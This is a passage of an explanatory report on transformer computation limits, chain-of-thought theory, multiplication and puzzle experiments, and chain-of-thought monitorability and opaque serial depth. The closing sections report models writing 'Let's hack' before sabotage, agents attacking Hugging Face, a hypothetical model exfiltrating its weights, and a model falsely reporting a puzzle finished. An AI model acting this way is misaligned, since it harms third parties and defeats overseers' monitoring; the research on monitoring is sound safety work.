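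3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

where d⊕ is the depth of a circuit that adds up n numbers, which is itself constant. For a network with 61 layers, like the largest K2-Horizon model, this comes to 552 + 122d⊕. The input length n does not appear in the formula, so the depth is the same for ten tokens as for a million.

The proof relies on the small number of bits. If the input has 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, and 10 bits can form only 1,024 different patterns. A circuit can therefore compute any function of these bits with a lookup table of 1,024 rows. The table takes three levels of gates: NOT gates, then one AND gate per row to recognise its pattern, then OR gates that combine the rows into the output. One transformer layer needs three such tables and two additions:

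| Step in the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Score the match between every pair of tokens, all pairs at once | 3 |
| Add up the scores, so that the weights can sum to 1 | d⊕ |
| Multiply each token's vector by its weight | 3 |
| Add up the weighted vectors | d⊕ |
| Apply the feed-forward network | 3 |

The total is 9 + 2d⊕ per layer, and the first 3 in the formula comes from the table of embeddings. The tables can hold any function of so few bits, so the proof does not depend on the exact form of the feed-forward network. For example, the limit would still apply if a mixture of experts replaced that network.

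The assumption about bits can also be relaxed. Chiang showed that a pass stays within TC0 even if the number of bits grows as a power of n, which is far more than any real model uses.

The limit comes from the same property that makes the transformer fast. Each token's new vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, so the hardware can compute all positions at once. But this also means that the number of layers limits how many steps can be carried out in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A recurrent network, by contrast, can take a thousand successive steps over a thousand words. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, and speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

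### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping two of them. We want to know the final order.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 2 | C B E D A |

The order of the swaps matters. If the first two had been made in the opposite order, the row after them would have been C A B D E instead of B C A D E. By contrast, if someone moves the minute hand of a clock forward by 10, 25 and 40 minutes, it ends in the same place whatever the order, so a circuit only has to add up the moves. Counting the swaps of the cups rules out only 60 of the 120 possible rows, based on whether the count is odd or even.

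We can still find the result faster than by following the swaps one by one. The first two swaps together amount to a single rearrangement of the row, and so do the third and fourth. If many helpers combine neighbouring pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it keeps growing, while a transformer has the same number of layers for every input, so a long enough sequence of swaps should need more rounds than the transformer can carry out.

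*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains why theorists like this type of problem. David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If shallow circuits could track the cups through any number of moves, they could also evaluate every formula of Chiang's kind, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The problem also resembles ordinary tasks, such as tracking who is where in a story or what value a variable has in a program.

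The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the row after each swap. It then makes one pass per swap, and each pass needs only one small lookup using the last row and the next swap, however long the sequence is.

### What written steps add

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that the same contrast holds for two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. The problems use whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, so that each number is one token. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly for problems of every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of that length. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out one operation at a time. Four layers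 are enough for the equations when the steps are written out.

Feng and colleagues explain this by what they call effective depth. Each pass is a shallow circuit, but the tokens a model writes become input to later passes. This connects the passes into one deep circuit, whose depth is proportional to the length of the chain of thought.

How much the model gains depends on how the chain's length grows with the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved so far. The results in the table assume precision that grows with log n, except in the last row.

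| Tokens written before the answer | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What the model could compute with the best possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic in n | 10 | Still at most the problems in TC0 |
| Linear in n | 1,000 | Everything that takes linear time, and at most what takes quadratic time |
| A power of n | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time |
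| No limit | No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

Ten extra passes add nothing in theory because so few tokens can form only a limited number of texts. A circuit can try all of these texts at once, check whether the model would have written every token in each one, and use the one that passes. The number of texts is a power of n, so the circuit still counts as polynomial in size, but the power can be huge. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary, ten tokens can form about 10⁵⁴ texts. A circuit of that size could not be built, so the second row doesn't mean that ten tokens of reasoning are useless in practice.

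The last two rows rest on proofs that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer can't hold the tape in its vectors, so it writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction the machine moved. To find the symbol now at the current position, it adds up all past moves to get the position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then. Attention does these tasks well. The proofs for linear and polynomial chains use an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches. A 2026 result for chains of unlimited length also covers ordinary softmax attention.

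The number of successive steps matters most, and extra parallel computing power does not replace them. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones. Their task gives the model a list of connections between points and asks which of two points can be reached from a third. One long chain can solve this by searching outward from the third point. A vote over chains of fixed length is still a shallow circuit, even if the number of chains grows polynomially with the size of the input, and under a standard conjecture it does hardly better than a coin toss.

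They get a sharper result in a simplified model where an algorithm can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. Suppose the connections form two separate paths, each 100 steps long, with the points in question at the ends. An algorithm that makes 99 lookups can always find the answer. One that makes 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time, and taking a majority vote over many runs doesn't improve its accuracy.

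None of these proofs requires the intermediate steps to be readable, so they don't show that people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

### From the theorem to a forecast

Merrill and Sabharwal concluded from their theorem that practical transformers are far from all-powerful. They listed problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly, including systems of linear equations and planning. They also stated the conditions under which these conclusions hold, and a forecast that relies on the conclusions has to include those conditions.

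The impossibility results rest on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Few theorists expect that it does, so this is the smallest worry for a forecaster. Still, the claim that one pass cannot track the cups is strictly a conjecture, even though it is proved that one pass stays within TC0.

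The results also concern inputs that grow without bound. They imply that a given network fails at some length, but don't specify that length. For the cups, we can make a rough estimate. If each round of combining pairs took two layers, a network with 61 layers would have room for 30 rounds, enough for about a billion swaps, which is far more text than current models can take in. So the theorem doesn't rule out that a network of this size, with the right weights, could track in a single pass every sequence of swaps short enough to give it.

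One limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture, and it shows that a proof about unlimited length may mean little in practice. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, however long the input. Under that assumption, a pass falls into AC0, the class of shallow circuits without counting gates, and mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports training small transformers to do this in one pass, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. Ordinary precision is enough for counting at such lengths, and accuracy was at least 99.7 percent in 15 of 18 training runs.

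Popular versions of the argument most often leave out the condition that the theorem describes a single pass. Every chatbot reads its own output, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a model which does so falls outside their formal setup. A chatbot's chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, in which case the lower rows of the table apply. If it can also run code, it doesn't need to follow the cups itself, because a program of a few lines can track them through any number of swaps. The claim that transformers cannot solve linear equations is therefore wrong about deployed models, even if the conjectures are true.

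### What training finds

These theorems concern expressivity, meaning what a transformer could compute with the right weights. Training may not find those weights, so a model can fail well before it reaches the limit of its design. He and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on tasks like the one with the cups.

They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. Their moves are more general than swaps, since each one may rearrange the whole row. When all 120 rearrangements are allowed, a circuit can count to tell whether the result is odd or even, then guess among the 60 rows that remain. On long sequences the ceiling is therefore 1/60, twice the accuracy of pure guessing. When only the 60 even rearrangements are allowed, counting doesn't help, and the ceiling equals the accuracy of guessing. Two comparison tasks have a ceiling of 100 percent.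 One works like the minute hand. The other combines two smaller sets of moves and depends on their order, but only in a limited way that a shallow circuit can handle.

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on these tasks without a chain of thought. To help them, the training supplied the correct running result at every position in the sequence. These are the results for 128 moves:

| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | Accuracy in one pass |
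|---|---|---|---|
| Minute hand | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Order matters in a limited way | 1.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Five cups, any rearrangement | 0.8% | 1.7% | about 1.7% |
| Five cups, even rearrangements only | 1.7% | 1.7% | about 1.7% |

The last two rows agree with the theory. The second row shows that training can fail to find a circuit that the design can express. The trained networks computed only the part of the answer that does not depend on order and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. The networks needed the extra help even to reach 100 percent in the first row. When trained only on the final answer, they stayed at guessing level on all four tasks, including the minute hand with eight moves.

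Depth had the effect the theory predicts. On the even rearrangements, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about the first 8, 30 and 110 moves respectively, and a longer input did not raise these numbers. Doubling the layers therefore roughly quadrupled the number of moves tracked. Three small networks are too few to show how this trend continues at 61 layers.

With a chain of thought that listed every intermediate row, the four-layer networks were always right at lengths up to 128. He and colleagues then replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a repeated template before the network gave its answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, the level of guessing. Under the theory, accuracy must drop this way for long enough inputs, because the network had carried out the successive steps only in the chain. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer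 did not change the drop.

Another of their results comes from training, though it looks like support for the theory. Accuracy stayed at the guessing level when the chain listed only every second row, or fewer. The theorem does not rule out combining two moves in one pass, and networks of the same depth had combined about 30 when training gave them the running results. The networks with the shorter chain did not learn to combine moves this way.

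Training sometimes finds solutions that theory shows are possible. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to lower the loss, can teach a one-layer transformer to track rearrangements by writing out the intermediate states. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only problems within TC0. Their network is much simpler than a language model and has no information about word order, so the proof shows that the skill can be learned in principle, but not how easily a large model would learn it.

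Whether the network can handle longer sequences than it trained on depends on the task. Tracking the whole row of cups should work on much longer sequences, because exactly one rearrangement leads from a given row to any other. Tracking a single cup works only up to a fixed multiple of the training length, because many rearrangements send that cup to the same place, and the network's attention spreads over moves that resemble the one it needs. One remedy is to have the network solve problems twice as long as those it trained on, train it on its own solutions, and repeat. Huang and colleagues proved that each round doubles the length the network can handle, up to the maximum in their setup.

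### Large models without their chain

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights on the even rearrangements. They described the moves in words as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations, and included a table of what each rotation does. With a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model named the right orientation 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model got more than 3 percent right at any length.

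The theorem can't explain this drop, although it resembles the collapse in the small networks. The task involved only four rotations, and a network with just two layers had kept track of about eight. The Qwen3 models also fell just as far on the two tasks with a ceiling of 100 percent, where the theory permits a correct answer in one pass. He and colleagues had expected hardly any drop there and report that they were wrong. The models seem to need to work through all these tasks step by step, even when a shortcut exists, because they never learned the shortcut.

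The same doubt applies to their test on MATH-500, a collection of mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. He and colleagues take this remaining accuracy as the share of problems that need no successive steps. But nobody knows the ceiling for one pass on a mathematics benchmark, and a model that has learned to rely on its chain may fail without it on problems that one pass could solve. The test measures how much these models depend on written reasoning, but it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training.

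## Multiplication and puzzle experiments read as limits of the architecture

Researchers have also looked for limits by testing models on problems that can be made gradually harder, because a proof about a single forward pass doesn't show where a chatbot will fail. Two such studies became well known because the models failed completely once the problems were large enough. Many readers concluded that transformers cannot reason through many steps.

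### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three tasks that require many small operations. The first is multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second is a logic puzzle in which clues such as "the Toyota owner lives directly left of the Ford owner" determine who lives in which house. The third is picking numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5.

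On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT got 55 percent right and GPT-4 got 59 percent. On all the tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. To test whether the models had seen too few training examples, the team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of them four digits by two. It then got nearly all new problems right if they were of the sizes it had trained on, but did much worse on larger ones. This gap remained when the team trained it to write out the working, and when they continued training far beyond the point where accuracy stopped rising, which cost $50,000 for the version without working.

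To find out what GPT-3 had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of small steps. For 7 × 49, the first step is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write and a 6 to carry. The next is 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, and joining the results gives 343. They then checked how often each step, along with the steps leading up to it, had appeared in the training problems. These fragments had appeared much more often for test problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. They concluded that transformers mostly match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning a general method.

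Some digits of a product are also easy to guess without any method. The team measured this by how much knowing some input digits X reduces the uncertainty H about an output digit Y:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

The result is 1 if X determines Y completely and 0 if X gives no information about Y. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so they score 1. The first digits score 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but the last digits score only about 0.10 for the second-to-last digit of the product. Models often got the beginning and end of an answer right when the answer as a whole was wrong.

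The evidence for fragment matching is correlational, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, but it fits the poor results on larger problems. It is weaker evidence about the architecture. They suggested that transformers may be "inherently limited" on such tasks and supported this with a proof that errors build up exponentially. The proof makes much the same assumptions as LeCun's formula, and they note that it applies to any system that estimates each step with some error. They also note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. Suitable weights therefore exist, at least in theory, but training had not found them.

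### The same network with different training

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on problems and answers, it got less than 1 percent of the products right. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

They then trained the small network with a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), by Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber. At first, the training examples contain the full written working. The developer deletes a few more tokens of it each round, until only the problem and the answer remain. The network reached 100 percent accuracy without writing any working.

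The digits that ordinary training failed to learn help explain the difference. To multiply 8331 by 5015, we can number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at zero. To get digit k of the answer, we multiply each pair of digits, one from each factor, whose positions add up to k, then sum these products and add the carry from digit k − 1. For k = 3 the sum is 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48. Adding the carry of 1 makes 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The carry of 1 depends on six earlier products, so digit 3 depends on ten of the sixteen products, while the last digit depends on only one.

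With ordinary training, the network soon learned the first digit of the answer and the last two. It later learned the third digit from the right, but never the four digits in the middle. It got about 81 percent of all digits right, although almost every complete answer was wrong. The successful network used attention in two stages. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed.

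Bai and colleagues found another way to teach the small network the middle digits. They added a term to the loss that rewarded it for keeping track of the running sum (the 49 in the example), and accuracy rose to 99 percent. Both methods give the network information about which intermediate results matter, so they aren't general remedies. The networks were also trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could handle longer ones, where GPT-3 had failed. But it rules out the architecture as the reason for the failure on four-digit numbers, since the same architecture scored under 1 percent or 100 percent depending on how it was trained.

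The way a problem is laid out may also matter. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a different arrangement of the digits in which a network with 321 weights can represent a multiplication rule for numbers of any length. That network is specialised for this task. The paper also overstates the transformer's failure at multiplication by calling it "total", since Bai's small transformer succeeded.

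Commercial models have improved too. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, Deng said that GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit multiplication, while the reasoning model o1 had trouble mainly beyond nine digits. A blogger has tested dozens of models on seven multiplication problems, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an earlier round, *are llms any good at mental math*, no model solved the last problem. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven problems in each of five attempts, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10 of 35 answers right. The blogger calls this an informal check, and the last problem is so regular that its answer may well appear in training text. Even so, language models can clearly do better than GPT-4's 59 percent on three-digit numbers.

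### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They used puzzles instead of the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen benchmark problems in training. They could also change a puzzle's difficulty without changing its rules, and check every move with a program.

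| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
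| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

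The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles became harder, but shorter ones near the size at which they started to fail. Most were still well below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Supplying an algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They blamed reasoning models in general, not the transformer specifically, but some critics of AI took the paper as proof that the models were only stochastic parrots.

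### How much output the Tower of Hanoi requires

To move n disks, we first move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 disks onto it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table assumes that a model writes each move in ten tokens. The last column shows how often the model would finish without an error if each move had a 99 percent chance of being right.

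| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The Apple team allowed Claude and DeepSeek 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, a complete answer for 15 disks would be five times the limit. The prompt also told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their chain of thought. Writing the list for 12 disks twice would exceed the limit, though a single copy fits.

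As in LeCun's formula, longer solutions were more likely to fail, because the team counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single error. But this doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so its error rate per move there was well below 1 percent. It sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the fiftieth move with 12, which would be unlikely if the error rate were constant.

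### Objections and replies

The best-known reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* came from Lawsen, who argued that the models failed because their answers had to be so long. The paper's revised version leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues defend the main result. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the model could have run out of tokens. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. It continued and reported at step 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

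Random sampling doesn't explain the failures either. With normal sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and none of the nine-disk ones. When the Apple team made it always choose its most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles.

Critics were right that the first version of the paper counted models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat for three people, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs. The revised version leaves those larger puzzles out. The team replies that most models already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves.

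Critics also asked why a model should list thousands of moves when it could write a short program that does so. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. This is a good reason to ban programs when testing whether a model can follow steps by itself, but a forecast about deployed systems has to account for models using programs.

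The experiment that gave the models an algorithm is less conclusive than it looks. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive method, so the model only had to carry out the steps. For Checker Jumping, it contained a general search procedure that tries every legal move and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that follows this procedure still has to explore many dead ends, so the lack of improvement on this puzzle provides little evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution.

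### A replication with another model

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test the objection about length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation.

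They also had two copies of the model take turns, which made the results worse. The pair began to have trouble at only four disks. In most failed attempts, they made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions. A change of set-up can therefore make a model fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four when the team used only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, where most of the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, which has very few solutions. Difficulty therefore depended more on the number of solutions than on the number of moves.

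Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten trials of each puzzle, on one model. They interpret the shorter chains of thought near the point of failure as a sign that the model recognises a hopeless task. A simpler possibility is that the model learned in training when long reasoning tends to help, and counting tokens can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Harder tests in 2026

Later models have done well on tests that look much harder than these puzzles. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning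 it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the original problems may therefore have caused some early failures, though they could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

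ARC-AGI-3 places a model in interactive environments whose rules it has to discover. Humans can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored no more than 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and the foundation reported two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Only the first score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. A reader who saw only that score might have blamed the model for failures that different software could prevent.

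Neither test repeats the Apple puzzles, so high scores on them don't prove that GPT-6 Astra could list 1,023 moves without a mistake. OpenAI also publishes little about how its models are designed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from changes to the architecture. But the results make it hard to argue that the failures of 2023 and 2025 showed a general barrier to reasoning in language models.

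### Finding the cause of a failure

A model can fail because of its architecture, its training, the prompt and surrounding software, or a fault in the test. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The network, with the same training | 12 layers instead of 2 for four-digit multiplication | Still below 1% |
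| Training | The training, with the same network | Written working that gradually disappears | From below 1% to 100% |
| Prompt | The way of asking, with the same model | A few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time | Still fails at about 8 disks |
| Software | The harness, with the same model | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | From 62.7% to 99.9% |
| Test | The problems, after checking that each has a solution | River Crossing | Gemini solves 100 pairs with a four-person boat |

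If one transformer solves a task under some form of training, the architecture doesn't prevent transformers of that size from solving it. A failure shows only that the methods tried so far did not work. To attribute a failure to the architecture, researchers need a proof, or at least evidence that the failure persists under very favourable training. The experiment with the five cups came close to meeting this standard, because the networks stayed at the theoretical limit even with extra help in training.

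No comparable evidence supports an architectural explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Once a model writes down its moves, each step needs little computation. Every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, and the rules leave only one legal choice for the moves in between. A direct test would train an open model on this procedure with up to six disks, then give it eight or ten. If it succeeded, the earlier failures came from training. The Apple team and Dellibarda Varela's team only tested finished models, so their experiments can't separate the effects of training and architecture.

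## Whether a model must write its reasoning down

A model that writes down every move of a puzzle leaves a record that people can read. On some tasks a transformer has to leave such a record, because one forward pass has a fixed number of layers and longer reasoning has to continue in the text. Many safety researchers hope to supervise AI agents by reading these records. The argument that transformers must write down long reasoning bears more directly on risk than any other argument from the architecture, but it would fail if developers changed one detail of the design.

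### Up through the layers and back through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, begins its argument with the routes that information can take inside a transformer. Information moves up from each layer to the next, and attention also carries it across to later tokens, but it never moves down. What layer 40 computes for one token can reach layer 41 at a later token, but it can't reach layer 3. A model with 61 layers can therefore carry out at most 61 layers' worth of successive steps before it has to produce a token. Only that token goes back to the bottom layer, as input to the next pass.

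Any longer chain of steps must therefore pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, which people also extend on paper when they do long division.

The architecture doesn't ensure that people can understand a model's written reasoning, since a network could in principle use the word "apple" to stand for anything. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be understandable because pre-training teaches models to use words much as people do. They define the externalized reasoning property as the claim that, on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it.

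The safety argument also depends on a premise about harm. A sophisticated cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights out of a company's computers unnoticed, would probably take a lot of planning. Some of that planning would then have to appear in the text, where a monitor (usually another AI model) could flag it. Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers helps because it puts no direct pressure on the wording of the chain. The chain may then reveal intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

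Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought before hacking or sabotaging. Reading the chains of thought of OpenAI's agents also helped investigators in July 2026, after they had attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called this one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

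These cases don't show that the models had to write such things. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from a propensity to do it, and they can't tell how much each contributed. The next round of training may remove the propensity, leaving the necessity, which lasts as long as the architecture does but applies only to tasks too long for a single pass.

### Opaque serial depth

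Judging which tasks are too long requires a measure of how much a model can do between one written token and the next. Counting layers is a crude measure, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers involve more successive operations than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing anything readable along the way.

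Like the theorists who proved limits on one pass, the three Google DeepMind researchers describe the network as a circuit. Their gates work on numbers of fixed precision instead of single bits. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The depth of a function f is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path through C)

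The circuit's size must grow no faster than some power of the number of weights, because otherwise a huge lookup table could make any network look shallow. For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the tokens as readable and end each path when it reaches one. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

Finding the true minimum would require comparing all possible circuits, which is practically impossible. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, and the network's own arithmetic is such a circuit. Most of the work is in correctly counting the rounds each sum takes. A gate adds only two numbers, so adding four takes two rounds, and adding n takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The paper's small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output.

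| Part of the network | Successive operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply by a weight, set negatives to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply by weights, add four numbers, set negatives to zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The bound is 9. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so they count only once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, then wrote a program that does it automatically. T is the number of tokens in the text, and the totals are for the longest text each model accepts.

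| Model | Formula found by hand | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Making a network wider adds many operations that run in parallel and few that must run one after another. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest model. The program's bounds are about 28 percent too high because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds, while a person needs hours. It needs only a network's design, so it can run before the network is trained.

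Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model they had specified for the purpose. It has 91 billion weights and uses about 11 billion of them on each token. That is close to the number in Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. The bound was 4,096 for the mixture of experts and 11,268 for Gemma. The researchers conclude that mixtures of experts are likely to have lower opaque serial depth than dense models.

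The figure of 4,096 is for a text of 512 tokens and Gemma's is for one of 131,072, but by the formula in the table, this difference in length accounts for only 128 steps of the gap. The number of layers matters more, and the test model has just 28. Experts run in parallel, so adding weights as experts adds almost no depth. But a mixture-of-experts model can also have many layers, and the largest K2-Horizon model has 61.

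### What counts as readable

These bounds assume that tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to justify this assumption. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is to ask what training optimised the text for, because text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably means what it appears to mean.

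Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a rule. Their measure comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that first published it on its blog in September 2026. An output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it in pre-training, from material that people can understand. This includes code and images as well as prose.
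- The developers have not added outputs without such an origin, for example invented symbols or raw vectors.
- They have not altered the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data, such as a code for its own internal states.

Sheffield and colleagues also require that training corrections never flow back through the output as if it were an adjustable quantity. Picking a token is a discrete choice, which blocks such corrections. If they could pass, training would reshape the output into whatever suited the next layer, whether or not it meant anything to a person.

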